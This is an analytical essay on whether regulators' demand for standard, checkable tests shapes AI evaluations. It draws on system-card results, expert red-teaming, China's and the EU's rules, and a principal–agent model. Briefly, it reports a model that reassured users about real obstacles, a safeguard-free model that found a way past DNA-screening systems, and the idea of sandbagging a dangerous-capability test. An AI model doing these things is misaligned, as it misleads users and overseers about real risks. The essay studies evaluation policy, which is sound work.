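# How regulators' need for standard, checkable tests affects the design of AI evaluations

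## Two ways to test an AI model

An AI evaluation is any structured attempt to find out what an AI model can do, tends to do, or causes. Companies run evaluations before they release a model, as do independent groups, and lawmakers have started to require them. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) noted that the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and that nobody had yet set standards for the quality of those evaluations.

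An official who has to act on an evaluation needs one that another team should be able to repeat and whose results should mean the same thing across companies. The official may also have to defend the resulting decision against a legal challenge. Some evaluations of advanced models meet these needs poorly because specialists decide what to try next based on the model's answers. People disagree about whether officials' needs lead evaluators to do less of this work, and hardly anyone has measured whether they do.

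### One risk, two tests

Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons show the difference well, because developers use both kinds. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model whose full biology and cybersecurity abilities are available only to vetted users. Anthropic has since announced a successor on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, but the *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, the document of test results that accompanies a release, includes both kinds of test on one model.

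The fixed test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. A typical question gives an experimental scenario, often with an image, and the test-taker must work out what went wrong or what to do next, according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test. Software marks the answers. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an earlier average of 0.221 for human experts. A standard test is an evaluation like this one, with fixed items, procedure and scoring, so that others can repeat it and compare results.

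Anthropic also gave the model to a panel of specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. In open-ended testing, testers probe a model without a fixed list of items and follow up whatever appears. This is called expert red-teaming when specialists do it to make the model do a particular harmful thing. Such an exercise can take weeks and mainly produces a written account. Anthropic's panel developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated how much it had helped, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

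If an official doubts these results, another laboratory can put the same virology questions to the same model. But a second panel would involve different people having different conversations, and with only three chemists, a single judgement can change the overall result a lot. Scores on the fixed test can also vary with its set-up. Anthropic had recently updated its VCT set-up. Under the old one, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56; under the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not think differences of that size are meaningful.

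Differences in set-up also make it hard to compare models from different companies. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's model a score of about 54% on the VCT when it runs without Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model use tools. That is four points below Mythos 5.1, but Opus 5's score also moved by four points when Anthropic changed only the set-up. An official could safely conclude that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1 beat the human experts by a wide margin, but could conclude little about which is better at virology. SecureBio's biologists also questioned GPT-5.6 Sol by hand. They found "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, though the model's limited judgement meant that human input was still necessary. Their verdict sounds similar to the 2 from Anthropic's biologists, but there is no common scale for comparing them.

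If a company appealed against a decision, the official could point to the question set and the score. The company's best reply would be that answering virology questions is a long way from building a weapon. The panel's ratings would be easier to challenge, because the company could ask why these experts were chosen and how to explain the zero. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* ("CB" is chemical and biological) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but raised a similar objection, that so much depended on subjective ratings from what may have been fewer than ten experts.

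The panel is most useful for finding things nobody had thought to ask about. Red-teamers found that the model's first plans were too optimistic and that it reassured users about real obstacles, though it readily revised its answers when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, while others carried them forward. Some of its dose and yield figures were guesses. These findings matter directly for judging who could make use of the model, and none of them can be inferred from a score of 0.58. Fixed tasks can also produce interesting findings if they leave the answer open. One of SecureBio's tasks is to design genetic sequences that evade DNA suppliers' screening, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards reliably found a known but inconvenient way past one commercial system.

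### From a score to a decision

Company safety policies usually rely on thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which a rule or policy requires action. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons is reached when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Its higher threshold is reached when a model can substitute for the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons. Both thresholds are described in words, and no test measures them directly.

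A pass mark is the score on a particular test that people take to show which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic's nearest equivalents are the scores at which it calls a result notable. On the VCT that is the expert average of 0.221. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen it is 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The model cleared all three marks, and Anthropic still wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether it had crossed the lower threshold. (It applies the matching protections anyway.)

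The mark and the threshold differ in validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures and whether its result holds outside the test. Reproducibility is whether another team following the same procedure gets the same result. A test can have one without the other. Anthropic also ran a DNA-screening task from SecureBio, whose automatic scoring should make it easy to repeat. But Anthropic suspects that the scoring rejects some workable designs and accepts some that would never yield a functional virus, and it intends to drop the test. Paskov and colleagues want evaluations to have both properties, but they accept that reproducibility may not suit every type. In those cases, they want evaluators to justify its absence.

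Tests also become saturated over time, which means leading models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic thinks this has happened to its test of automated influence campaigns, which is partly why it classed the latest result as inconclusive. A score of 0.58 on the VCT still leaves room for improvement, but the test's threshold for a notable score, 0.221, has become less useful because recent Claude models score between 0.55 and 0.59.

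Every score also depends on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, tools, more attempts or further training. Anthropic ran several of its tests on an earlier version of the model without safety training, because refusals lower scores. The outside reviewers suspected that Anthropic had still done too little elicitation on another test, which involves modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, and the reviewers estimated that hiring such people costs roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had a budget of a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), worth about $50. A fixed budget makes a test easier to repeat, but it may also make a model look weaker than it is.

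Question sets and expert panels don't show whether a would-be attacker does better with the model than without it. A human uplift study tests this by comparing people with and without AI help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large one from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Non-experts, most of them with a little relevant education, wrote attack plans. Some had only public tools such as a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some planned without it on one day and revised with it on another. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's help was sometimes rated equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material gain for its users only in the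 radiological domain, so expert-level text does not always make its readers measurably better planners.

Exploratory model science, which studies how a model behaves and why, is even further from producing something an official could file. It has no pass mark and often no hypothesis fixed in advance. The best-known example is interpretability research, which looks for the computations inside a network that produce a given behaviour. Its results may eventually suggest a test, but researchers cannot promise one when they start.

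### What "standard" can mean

Someone who asks for standard tests may want a standard reporting format, a standard procedure, a standard set of items, or a standard pass mark.

A reporting format specifies what evaluators disclose. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for chemical and biological tests that includes the number of items, the grading method, the exact model version, the elicitation techniques, and the results that would rule a danger in or out. They state that it concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could satisfy the whole checklist by honestly describing a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers a little more of the evaluation itself, with entries for the hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules that evaluators set before the run.

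A standard procedure fixes the steps of a test but not its content. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has 33 guidelines for human uplift studies and advises holding the model version constant throughout the trial. A procedure also has to specify what the model is compared with, as two uplift studies show. Gupta and colleagues compared the model with public tools. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model helps a novice more than Kimi K3, a model from another developer. A finding of "no uplift" would mean no gain over a search engine in the first study and no gain over a rival AI in the second.

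Procedural rules can also favour one kind of test without anyone intending it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a minimum coefficient of agreement between graders of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 where the scores feed into compliance or regulatory reporting (1 is perfect agreement). These minimums seem reasonable when graders mark the same answers, but in open-ended work each expert may pursue a different scenario, so the experts have no common material on which to agree or disagree.

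The VCT provides a standard set of items. TakeoverBench, quoting an earlier Anthropic system card, says it tracks the VCT because the test is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. As the Claude and GPT scores showed, results on the same items can still differ by several points without a common procedure. There is also no shared pass mark. Anthropic chose to treat 0.221 as notable, but another company could ask the same questions and pick a different number, or none.

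A regulator can require a standard reporting checklist, fixed test items or a common pass mark without requiring the others, and much of the dispute comes from treating these demands as one. Adapting a reporting checklist to a red-teaming exercise takes some writing time. Developers can train their models on fixed items, and a common pass mark gives them a reason to do so. A strong objection to a compulsory pass mark may therefore barely apply to a reporting checklist.

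### The two claims

The worry about regulators' demand for standard tests consists of two claims. The first is that the demand displaces other work, so that evaluators do less open-ended elicitation, expert red-teaming and exploratory science than they otherwise would. Good evidence for this would be staff time or money that moved away from such work after a rule took effect, but only in the companies and risk areas the rule covers. So would testimony from evaluators who dropped a line of enquiry because its results would not count with regulators. Evidence against it would be open-ended work that held steady or grew alongside the standard tests, or companies that took up red-teaming only because a rule required it.

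Counting the tests in published documents reveals little about how companies divide their effort between the two kinds of testing. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and its system card contains both kinds. Neither has fully replaced the other there, but the share of effort given to each could have changed greatly without the card showing it. Regulation is also not the only reason for using automated tests. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision, who are not regulators, asked for more of them because expert judgement is slow and may become impractical as models improve. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), regulators tend to specify why they require evaluation and let industry decide how to do it. If that is right, much of any regulatory pressure towards fixed test items must be indirect,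 arising from what companies expect officials to accept.

The other claim is that regulators' demand for standard, checkable tests makes results easier to game or quicker to go out of date. Gaming means raising a test score without improving what the test is meant to measure. (On a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score is convenient, it means getting a low score from a model that remains capable.) The claim would be supported if scores improved on the official items but not on fresh items of the same kind, and the gap appeared after a rule attached consequences to the score. It would also be supported if rules kept a pass mark long after every leading model had cleared it. It would be weakened if official and fresh scores moved together, or if tests with no role in regulation went out of date just as fast, since the more likely cause would then be the pace of AI progress. The comparison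 also has to include the weaknesses of open-ended testing. A developer can choose lenient experts or give them too little time, and an outsider might find that harder to detect than a suspicious score.

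## What regulators ask for, and why

Regulators want fixed tests mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. An agency that clears one company's model and blocks another's has to show that it treated similar cases the same way. If both models answered the same questions and were marked the same way, the agency can compare their scores directly.

The blocked company can also go to court. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. Judges often have to decide whether an agency followed its own procedure, but they are much less qualified to judge whether a virologist was right to rate a model's advice as expert.

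Companies want to know in advance what will count as compliance. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary document on how providers can meet their duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways. Twenty-one organisations have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the outside experts who led the drafting of that chapter, wrote into its objectives that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

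Officials also tend to know less about the models than the developers do. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They called the existing staff excellent but too few, and worried that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has hired specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind although it has no regulation to enforce. Having such specialists and no enforcement role probably affects how AISI tests, because it can follow up whatever looks interesting in a model without having to defend a ruling afterwards. The Commission's AI Office does have to defend its rulings and, according to the chairs, has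 too few people who could do the same work.

### Distrust and legibility

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules mostly when outsiders distrust their judgement, and that experts with a secure position tend to resist such rules. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's calculations when a project threatened them, and over the next two decades federal agencies wrote increasingly uniform rules about what counted as a benefit and how to price it. The 1936 law required very little of this detail, most of which came from having to defend one project after another against opponents.

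Porter also described experts who resisted fixed rules, a position close to that of today's red-teamers. In 1853 a committee of the British Parliament wanted a simple way to tell sound life-insurance companies from unsound ones. Leading actuaries told it that no fixed rule would work and that only a skilled actuary who knew the particular company could judge. The law Parliament passed in 1870, which the actuaries accepted, mainly required companies to publish their accounts in a set form. The equivalent for AI would be a required reporting format without a pass mark.

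The term "legible" comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by the political scientist James Scott. It describes something that an official can read, check and compare without being an expert in it. Scott's best-known case is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. State foresters wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, so they counted the trees by size and ignored everything else that grew there. Their successors planted new forests that were easy to count, with a single species in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did much worse because the planters had cleared away the undergrowth and mixed species that kept the soil fertile.

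Foresters did the old forest little harm by counting its timber, but they damaged it when they began planting to suit the count. People worry about a similar step in AI evaluation, from reporting a score to organising the work around it. But Scott also recorded that uniform measures helped ordinary people. Before France had them, a landlord could take more grain in dues by using a bigger basket, and peasants were among those who asked for a single national measure. A small AI developer might want a fixed test for much the same reason, if it suspects that officials give its larger rivals the benefit of the doubt.

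These histories cover other fields, so they can only suggest what to look for in this one. If Porter's account applies here, the pressure for fixed numbers should grow once companies start contesting decisions, whatever the original law said.

### Three institutes test one model

Regulators would also like a test result from one country to count in another. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how government AI safety institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore explored the difficulty of this in late 2024. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, on the same public question sets. They knew that two of the sets were probably saturated, but the scores mattered little because they were studying the testing process.

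One set, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. But Singapore's first result was 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the discrepancy to how the software picked out the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%. More than half of the errors in its first run had come from the test software, which nobody could have known from the score alone.

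On the other set, SQuAD2.0, nobody had made a mistake. It tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model will invent something. The teams chose different prompts on purpose:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
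| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to this test | 82.7 |

With a pass mark of 80, the same model would pass in the US and fail in the other two countries. The UK and US scores were 9.4 points apart, but the teams reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, so those margins don't include the effect of prompt choice.

The right score depends on what the official wants to know. The US figure is the best of the three for judging how much the model can do, though somebody with more time might have pushed it higher. Any of these set-ups might serve for deciding which of two models is better, provided that both models get the same one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found it useful to report a spread of scores across different prompting strategies, which describes the model more fully but is awkward for anyone who has to compare a single number with a pass mark. The teams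 also discussed registering the details of experiments before running them and agreeing how to report negative results.

Countries also differ in language. The US institute ran a third set, MMMLU, in fourteen languages, and the model did better in English than in any other language and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), published under the network's new name, the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports a second joint exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

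The third exercise, in the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), moved on to agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The European Commission, which took part, again stressed that small changes in an evaluation's design can greatly affect its results, and it considered traditional methods inadequate for the complexity of what agents do. An agent test has more details to fix than a question set does, such as the tools, the time limit and the simulated environment, and evaluators can't adapt the details that a protocol fixes to the model they are testing.

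The exercises are therefore a good argument for standard procedures, or at least for recording the procedure in full, but a weak one for pass marks. The institutes were cooperating, met weekly and used an open model, yet they still had to read each other's code to find out why their results on school mathematics differed. A regulator and a company in a dispute would find it harder to trace such a difference.

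### China's pass marks

China has set pass marks. A company whose generative AI service could shape public opinion must file it with the authorities, and it submits a safety assessment with the filing. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets out what the assessment should contain. The company may do the assessment itself or hire another organisation.

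The company starts by building a bank of test questions. TC260 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that conflicts with "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting terrorism or pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The bank should contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose which risks the remaining 870 questions cover. It should update the bank at least once a month.

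The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and checks the model's answers. It does this three times, once with human markers, once with a keyword filter and once with a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories). Each time, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Two further banks of at least 500 questions test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

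A national standard based on this document, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025 under the number GB/T 45654-2025. The main figures are the same, but their status has changed:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Mark | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks | Main text |
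| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Appendix "for Reference" |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | Appendix "for Reference" |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix "for Reference" |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix "for Reference" |

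The 90% mark works well statistically. A model that answers 88% of the question bank acceptably has less than a one-in-thirty chance of reaching 90% on a random 1,000 questions, while a model at 92% has a more than 99% chance. An official can read the result without knowing anything about language models.

The question bank is a weaker basis for comparison because each company writes its own questions. The tests share risk categories, minimum quantities and a pass mark, but two services that both score 93% may have faced tests of very different difficulty. The 2024 document is also less strict about the bank than about the score. TC260 uses "should" for the 2,000-question minimum and "shall" for the 90% pass mark, and a company that misses a "should" in that part of the document can still conclude that it fully meets the requirements.

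Under the 2024 document, a company could miss a "shall" if it explained, with proof, that it had achieved the same safety effect by other means. It would then conclude that it partially met the requirements overall. TC260 described the document as a reference for the authorities' own judgement. The assessment methods in the 2025 appendix are less flexible. A company is compliant on an item if it obtains every expected result, and non-compliant otherwise. But the State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as "recommended", and CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published a translation of the text, considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts.

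For much of the 2025 assessment, assessors read policies, technical plans and logs to check how the company trained, monitors and updates its model, rather than testing the model itself. The main text also suggests that developers build a bank of questions that draw risky output from their particular model, which they could hardly do without probing it, and then use those questions to improve the model before testing it again.

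For the debate about dangerous capabilities, the most important feature of the Chinese rules is that their pass marks cover only the content of answers, which a marker can usually judge by reading them. TC260 also told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware or help to create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no questions, sample or pass rate for these long-term dangers. So even the country with the most detailed pass marks has not applied them to the risks for which companies bring in expert red-teamers.

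The number of cases may explain part of the preference for fixed marks. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 generative AI services completed China's national filing in 2025, and that the total since April 2024 had reached 748. The 2025 figure works out to eight or nine a week, too many for each to get weeks of expert attention. The EU's safety chapter, by contrast, was drafted on the assumption that its duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

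### The EU's law and its Code

The AI Act has a single clause on how companies should evaluate their most capable models. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The clause requires standard procedures but doesn't specify any questions or a score.

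The two parts of the quoted phrase are hard to satisfy together. In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research beyond that. A protocol normally becomes standard after most of a field has accepted it, and by then the forefront has usually moved. The Code deals with this mostly by emphasising the state of the art. Its rules on evaluation list technical standards as one of several optional ways to show that a result is reproducible.

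CSET called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. Its main rule on evaluation, Measure 3.2, requires methods that suit the model and the risk. These must include open-ended testing, so a company that ran only fixed tests would break the Code. The stated purpose of open-ended testing is to find unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's capabilities, and properties that nobody designed. The Code's examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies.

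Companies must also elicit at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers could, and give evaluators access, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. They must allow enough time for testing, and the drafters consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most risks and methods. With some exceptions, independent outsiders must test the model too. Under Measure 1.2, automated tests serve separately as lighter checks during development and don't have to meet the full quality requirements.

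After testing, companies have considerable freedom in how they express the result. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but the estimate can be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical", or a probability range. Measure 4.1 is stricter. For each of four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation), the company must define "measurable" tiers of risk based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

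How much pressure this creates for fixed tests depends on what "measurable" means, which the glossary doesn't define. On a narrow reading, each tier needs a number that some test can produce. On a broader one, each tier only needs evidence that can show whether the model has reached it, so a threshold in words would qualify, such as Anthropic's about significantly helping people with basic technical training. The broader reading fits better with the permission to give qualitative estimates and with the required safety margin, which has to allow for evaluators failing to bring out everything the model can do. But a company that wants to avoid an argument with the AI Office has an obvious reason to choose numerical tiers. Loss of control is the hardest case, because the chapter makes tiers compulsory there and few people would claim to have a good scale for it.

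The reporting rules are meant to let officials check how a company produced its scores. Under Measure 7.3, the company must describe how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, including its elicitation methods, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Five samples can easily miss a fault. The one in Singapore's first mathematics run spoiled roughly 6 answers in every 100, so five random transcripts would have a little more than a 25% chance of including a spoiled answer, compared with about 96% for 50 transcripts. The AI Office can demand more samples, so the safeguard may depend on whether it has the staff to read them.

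The Code comes closest to favouring fixed tests in Appendix 3, which contains the quality requirements. Evaluations must be reproducible and valid, both within the test and as a guide to behaviour outside it. The appendix covers the evaluations that Measure 3.2 requires, including open-ended testing, so on a plain reading an expert's exploratory session must be reproducible too.

A company can save every prompt and setting so that somebody else can replay the conversation, or ask a second team to confirm a particular finding, such as a reliable way around a safeguard. Neither would reproduce the search that led to the finding. The glossary's examples of good evidence include large samples, statistical significance, repeated runs and agreement between annotators, all of which are easier to supply for a question set than for such a search. These examples are only illustrative, but a cautious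 compliance team would probably still find a benchmark easier to document than conflicting judgments from chemists.

Appendix 2.2 does make some obligations depend on benchmark scores. It allows a company to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model with respect to a particular risk. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, allowing for a negligible margin. If the model qualifies, the company doesn't need to have independent outsiders evaluate it for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. A model that qualifies on every risk is also exempt from the six-monthly report.

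That sensibly saves effort when a small model plainly adds no danger. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no design difference that would materially raise the risk. Still, low scores on fixed tests help excuse a company from outside testing, including open-ended testing, which makes this provision the first place to look for displacement in EU rules.

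Under Article 55, companies can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard for the same duties. A company that complies with the standard is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers, which is stronger protection than the Code offers. If the standard specified particular tests, companies would have good reason to run them and few legal reasons to do more.

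### Audits and published frameworks in the United States

California's frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, lets large developers choose their own tests and risk thresholds. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

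An earlier California bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have reported on whether the developer had complied with the bill, including by following its own safety protocol, assessed its internal controls, and recorded any failures to comply. This would have resembled a financial audit, which checks whether a company's accounts follow the rules without judging the quality of the business. The auditor would not have had to test the model or decide whether the company's tests were the right ones.

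Neither approach requires a fixed test, but both could encourage one. An auditor can easily confirm that a company ran a named benchmark at the promised stage and reported the score. A claim that the company "probed the model thoroughly" is harder to confirm and easier for a lawyer to dispute. So a company that expects an audit, or a penalty for breaking its own promises, has some reason to promise named tests and stay vague about the rest. It could also promise open-ended work that an auditor can check, such as a set number of days of expert work with an unrestricted model and a written account of what the experts found.

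### How many of these rules turn on a score

Of the rules described here, only the two Chinese documents set a pass rate for a model's answers. Both concern what a chatbot says to the public, and both let the company choose the questions. Article 55 calls for both standard procedures and adversarial testing. The Code requires its signatories to do open-ended testing, and uses a comparison of scores only as one condition for lighter treatment. The California law relies on disclosure and holding companies to their own commitments, and the audits in the vetoed bill would have checked compliance.

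This is evidence against the simplest displacement claim, that regulators order pass/fail tests for dangerous capabilities and companies drop everything else. If displacement is happening, it must come from companies' guesses about what an understaffed office will accept, the appeal of commitments that are easy to audit, or the exemption for models with low scores. All are plausible, but a reader can't establish any of them from the legal texts.

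The texts are also new, and most of the Corps of Engineers' rules came after the law. If the systemic-risk duties continue to cover about a dozen companies, the AI Office can perhaps read long reports and argue about them. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to narrow the definition. If it doesn't, the AI Office will face a caseload more like China's, and fixed pass marks will be much more attractive than they were when the Code was written.

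## Whether demand for standard tests displaces other evaluation work

Regulators can draw evaluators' time away from open-ended work without ordering anyone to drop it. When a rule or tender requires a particular deliverable, managers and funders reward people for producing it, and evaluators spend days on it that they would have spent on something else. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper about a machine-learning conference, gives the example of a cyber-risk policy based on CyBench, a set of hacking tasks. The policy could require developers to run CyBench and report the scores, or to add protections if their AI agents score highly. Either requirement would give managers good reason to make sure someone on staff can run CyBench.

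Demand for standard tests may not displace other evaluation work. The regulator may also ask for open-ended work, as the EU's Code does. A manager may treat the new test as a formality and give it to a junior engineer for a week. Or the company may hire more people instead of moving the ones it has. So it's useful to know how strong the reward for standard tests has to be before it displaces much other work.

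### A model of two tasks

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. One of their examples was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

In the model, an agent (here the evaluator) puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort, x₁ = t₁ + ε₁ and x₂ = t₂ + ε₂, and pays a fixed wage β plus α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. The effort costs the agent C(t₁, t₂) and is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the employer. The agent adds effort to each task until the pay for a little more equals its cost, so α₁ = C₁ and α₂ = C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the marginal costs of effort on each task. If an hour is equally tiring on either task, the agent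 will work on both only if they pay the same rate, and will otherwise put no effort into the worse-paid one.

Now suppose the second task produces no usable signal, so α₂ = 0, and the agent does some of it anyway out of interest or professional pride. The best rate for the first task is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The double subscripts on C show how the cost of extra effort on one task changes with effort on that task or the other. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of that unmeasured work. The employer should therefore reduce the reward for the measured task by the value of the work it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further if the signal is noisy (σ₁²) and the agent dislikes risk (r), because pay then depends partly on luck.

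But C₁₂ can also be negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. Then the reward for the measured task should go up, because paying for that task produces more of the unmeasured one too. So much of the dispute about displacement is about the sign of C₁₂, or whether standard tests and open-ended work compete for the same people's time or make each other easier.

Suppose standard tests and open-ended work compete for 100 days of a team's time, with s days going to standard tests and o days to open-ended work. The value of each grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so doubling the value takes four times as many days. Both kinds of work matter equally, so their true combined value is 0.5√s + 0.5√o, which is highest when the team spends 50 days on each. But the managers expect a regulator to look mainly at the standard tests, so they reward the team according to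 0.8√s + 0.2√o.

The team's reward is highest when one more day would add the same amount on either kind of work, which happens when 0.8/√s = 0.2/√o. Then √s is four times √o, so s is sixteen times o. The team spends about 94 days on standard tests and 6 on open-ended work, and the true value falls by about 14%. With less uneven weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the split is 69/31 and the loss is only 2%.

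Regulation may also bring bigger budgets, which changes the picture:

| Days available | Reward weights | Standard tests | Open-ended work | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| 100 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 94 | 6 | 6.06 |
| 136 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 128 | 8 | 7.07 |
| 850 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 800 | 50 | 17.68 |

If the budget grows 8.5 times, open-ended work returns to 50 days, but its share is only 6% because the rewards still favor standard tests as much as before. A count of red-teamers would therefore show no change, even though open-ended work's share of the budget had collapsed. Total value recovers much sooner, at a budget of 136 days, but only because the formula lets more standard testing make up for less open-ended work. Extra standard testing can't do that for a danger nobody has written a question about.

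Whether open-ended work was displaced at the team with 850 days depends on where the money came from. If the team would have had 850 days anyway, equal rewards would have given open-ended work 425 of them, so the tilt reduced it by 375 days. If the rule itself brought in the extra 750 days, the team does exactly as much open-ended work as it would have without the rule. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about displacement because they assume different things about the budget.

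The weights and square roots are invented. Evidence about the weights has to come from what officials write and buy, and from how companies respond.

### What the official guides cover

Official guidance does favour standard tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from July 2026, comes from the same group of government bodies that tested Llama 3.1 together. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers, and its readers are outside evaluators who run tests that already exist. The Network put six other kinds of work out of scope:

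- red-teaming
- tests of agents
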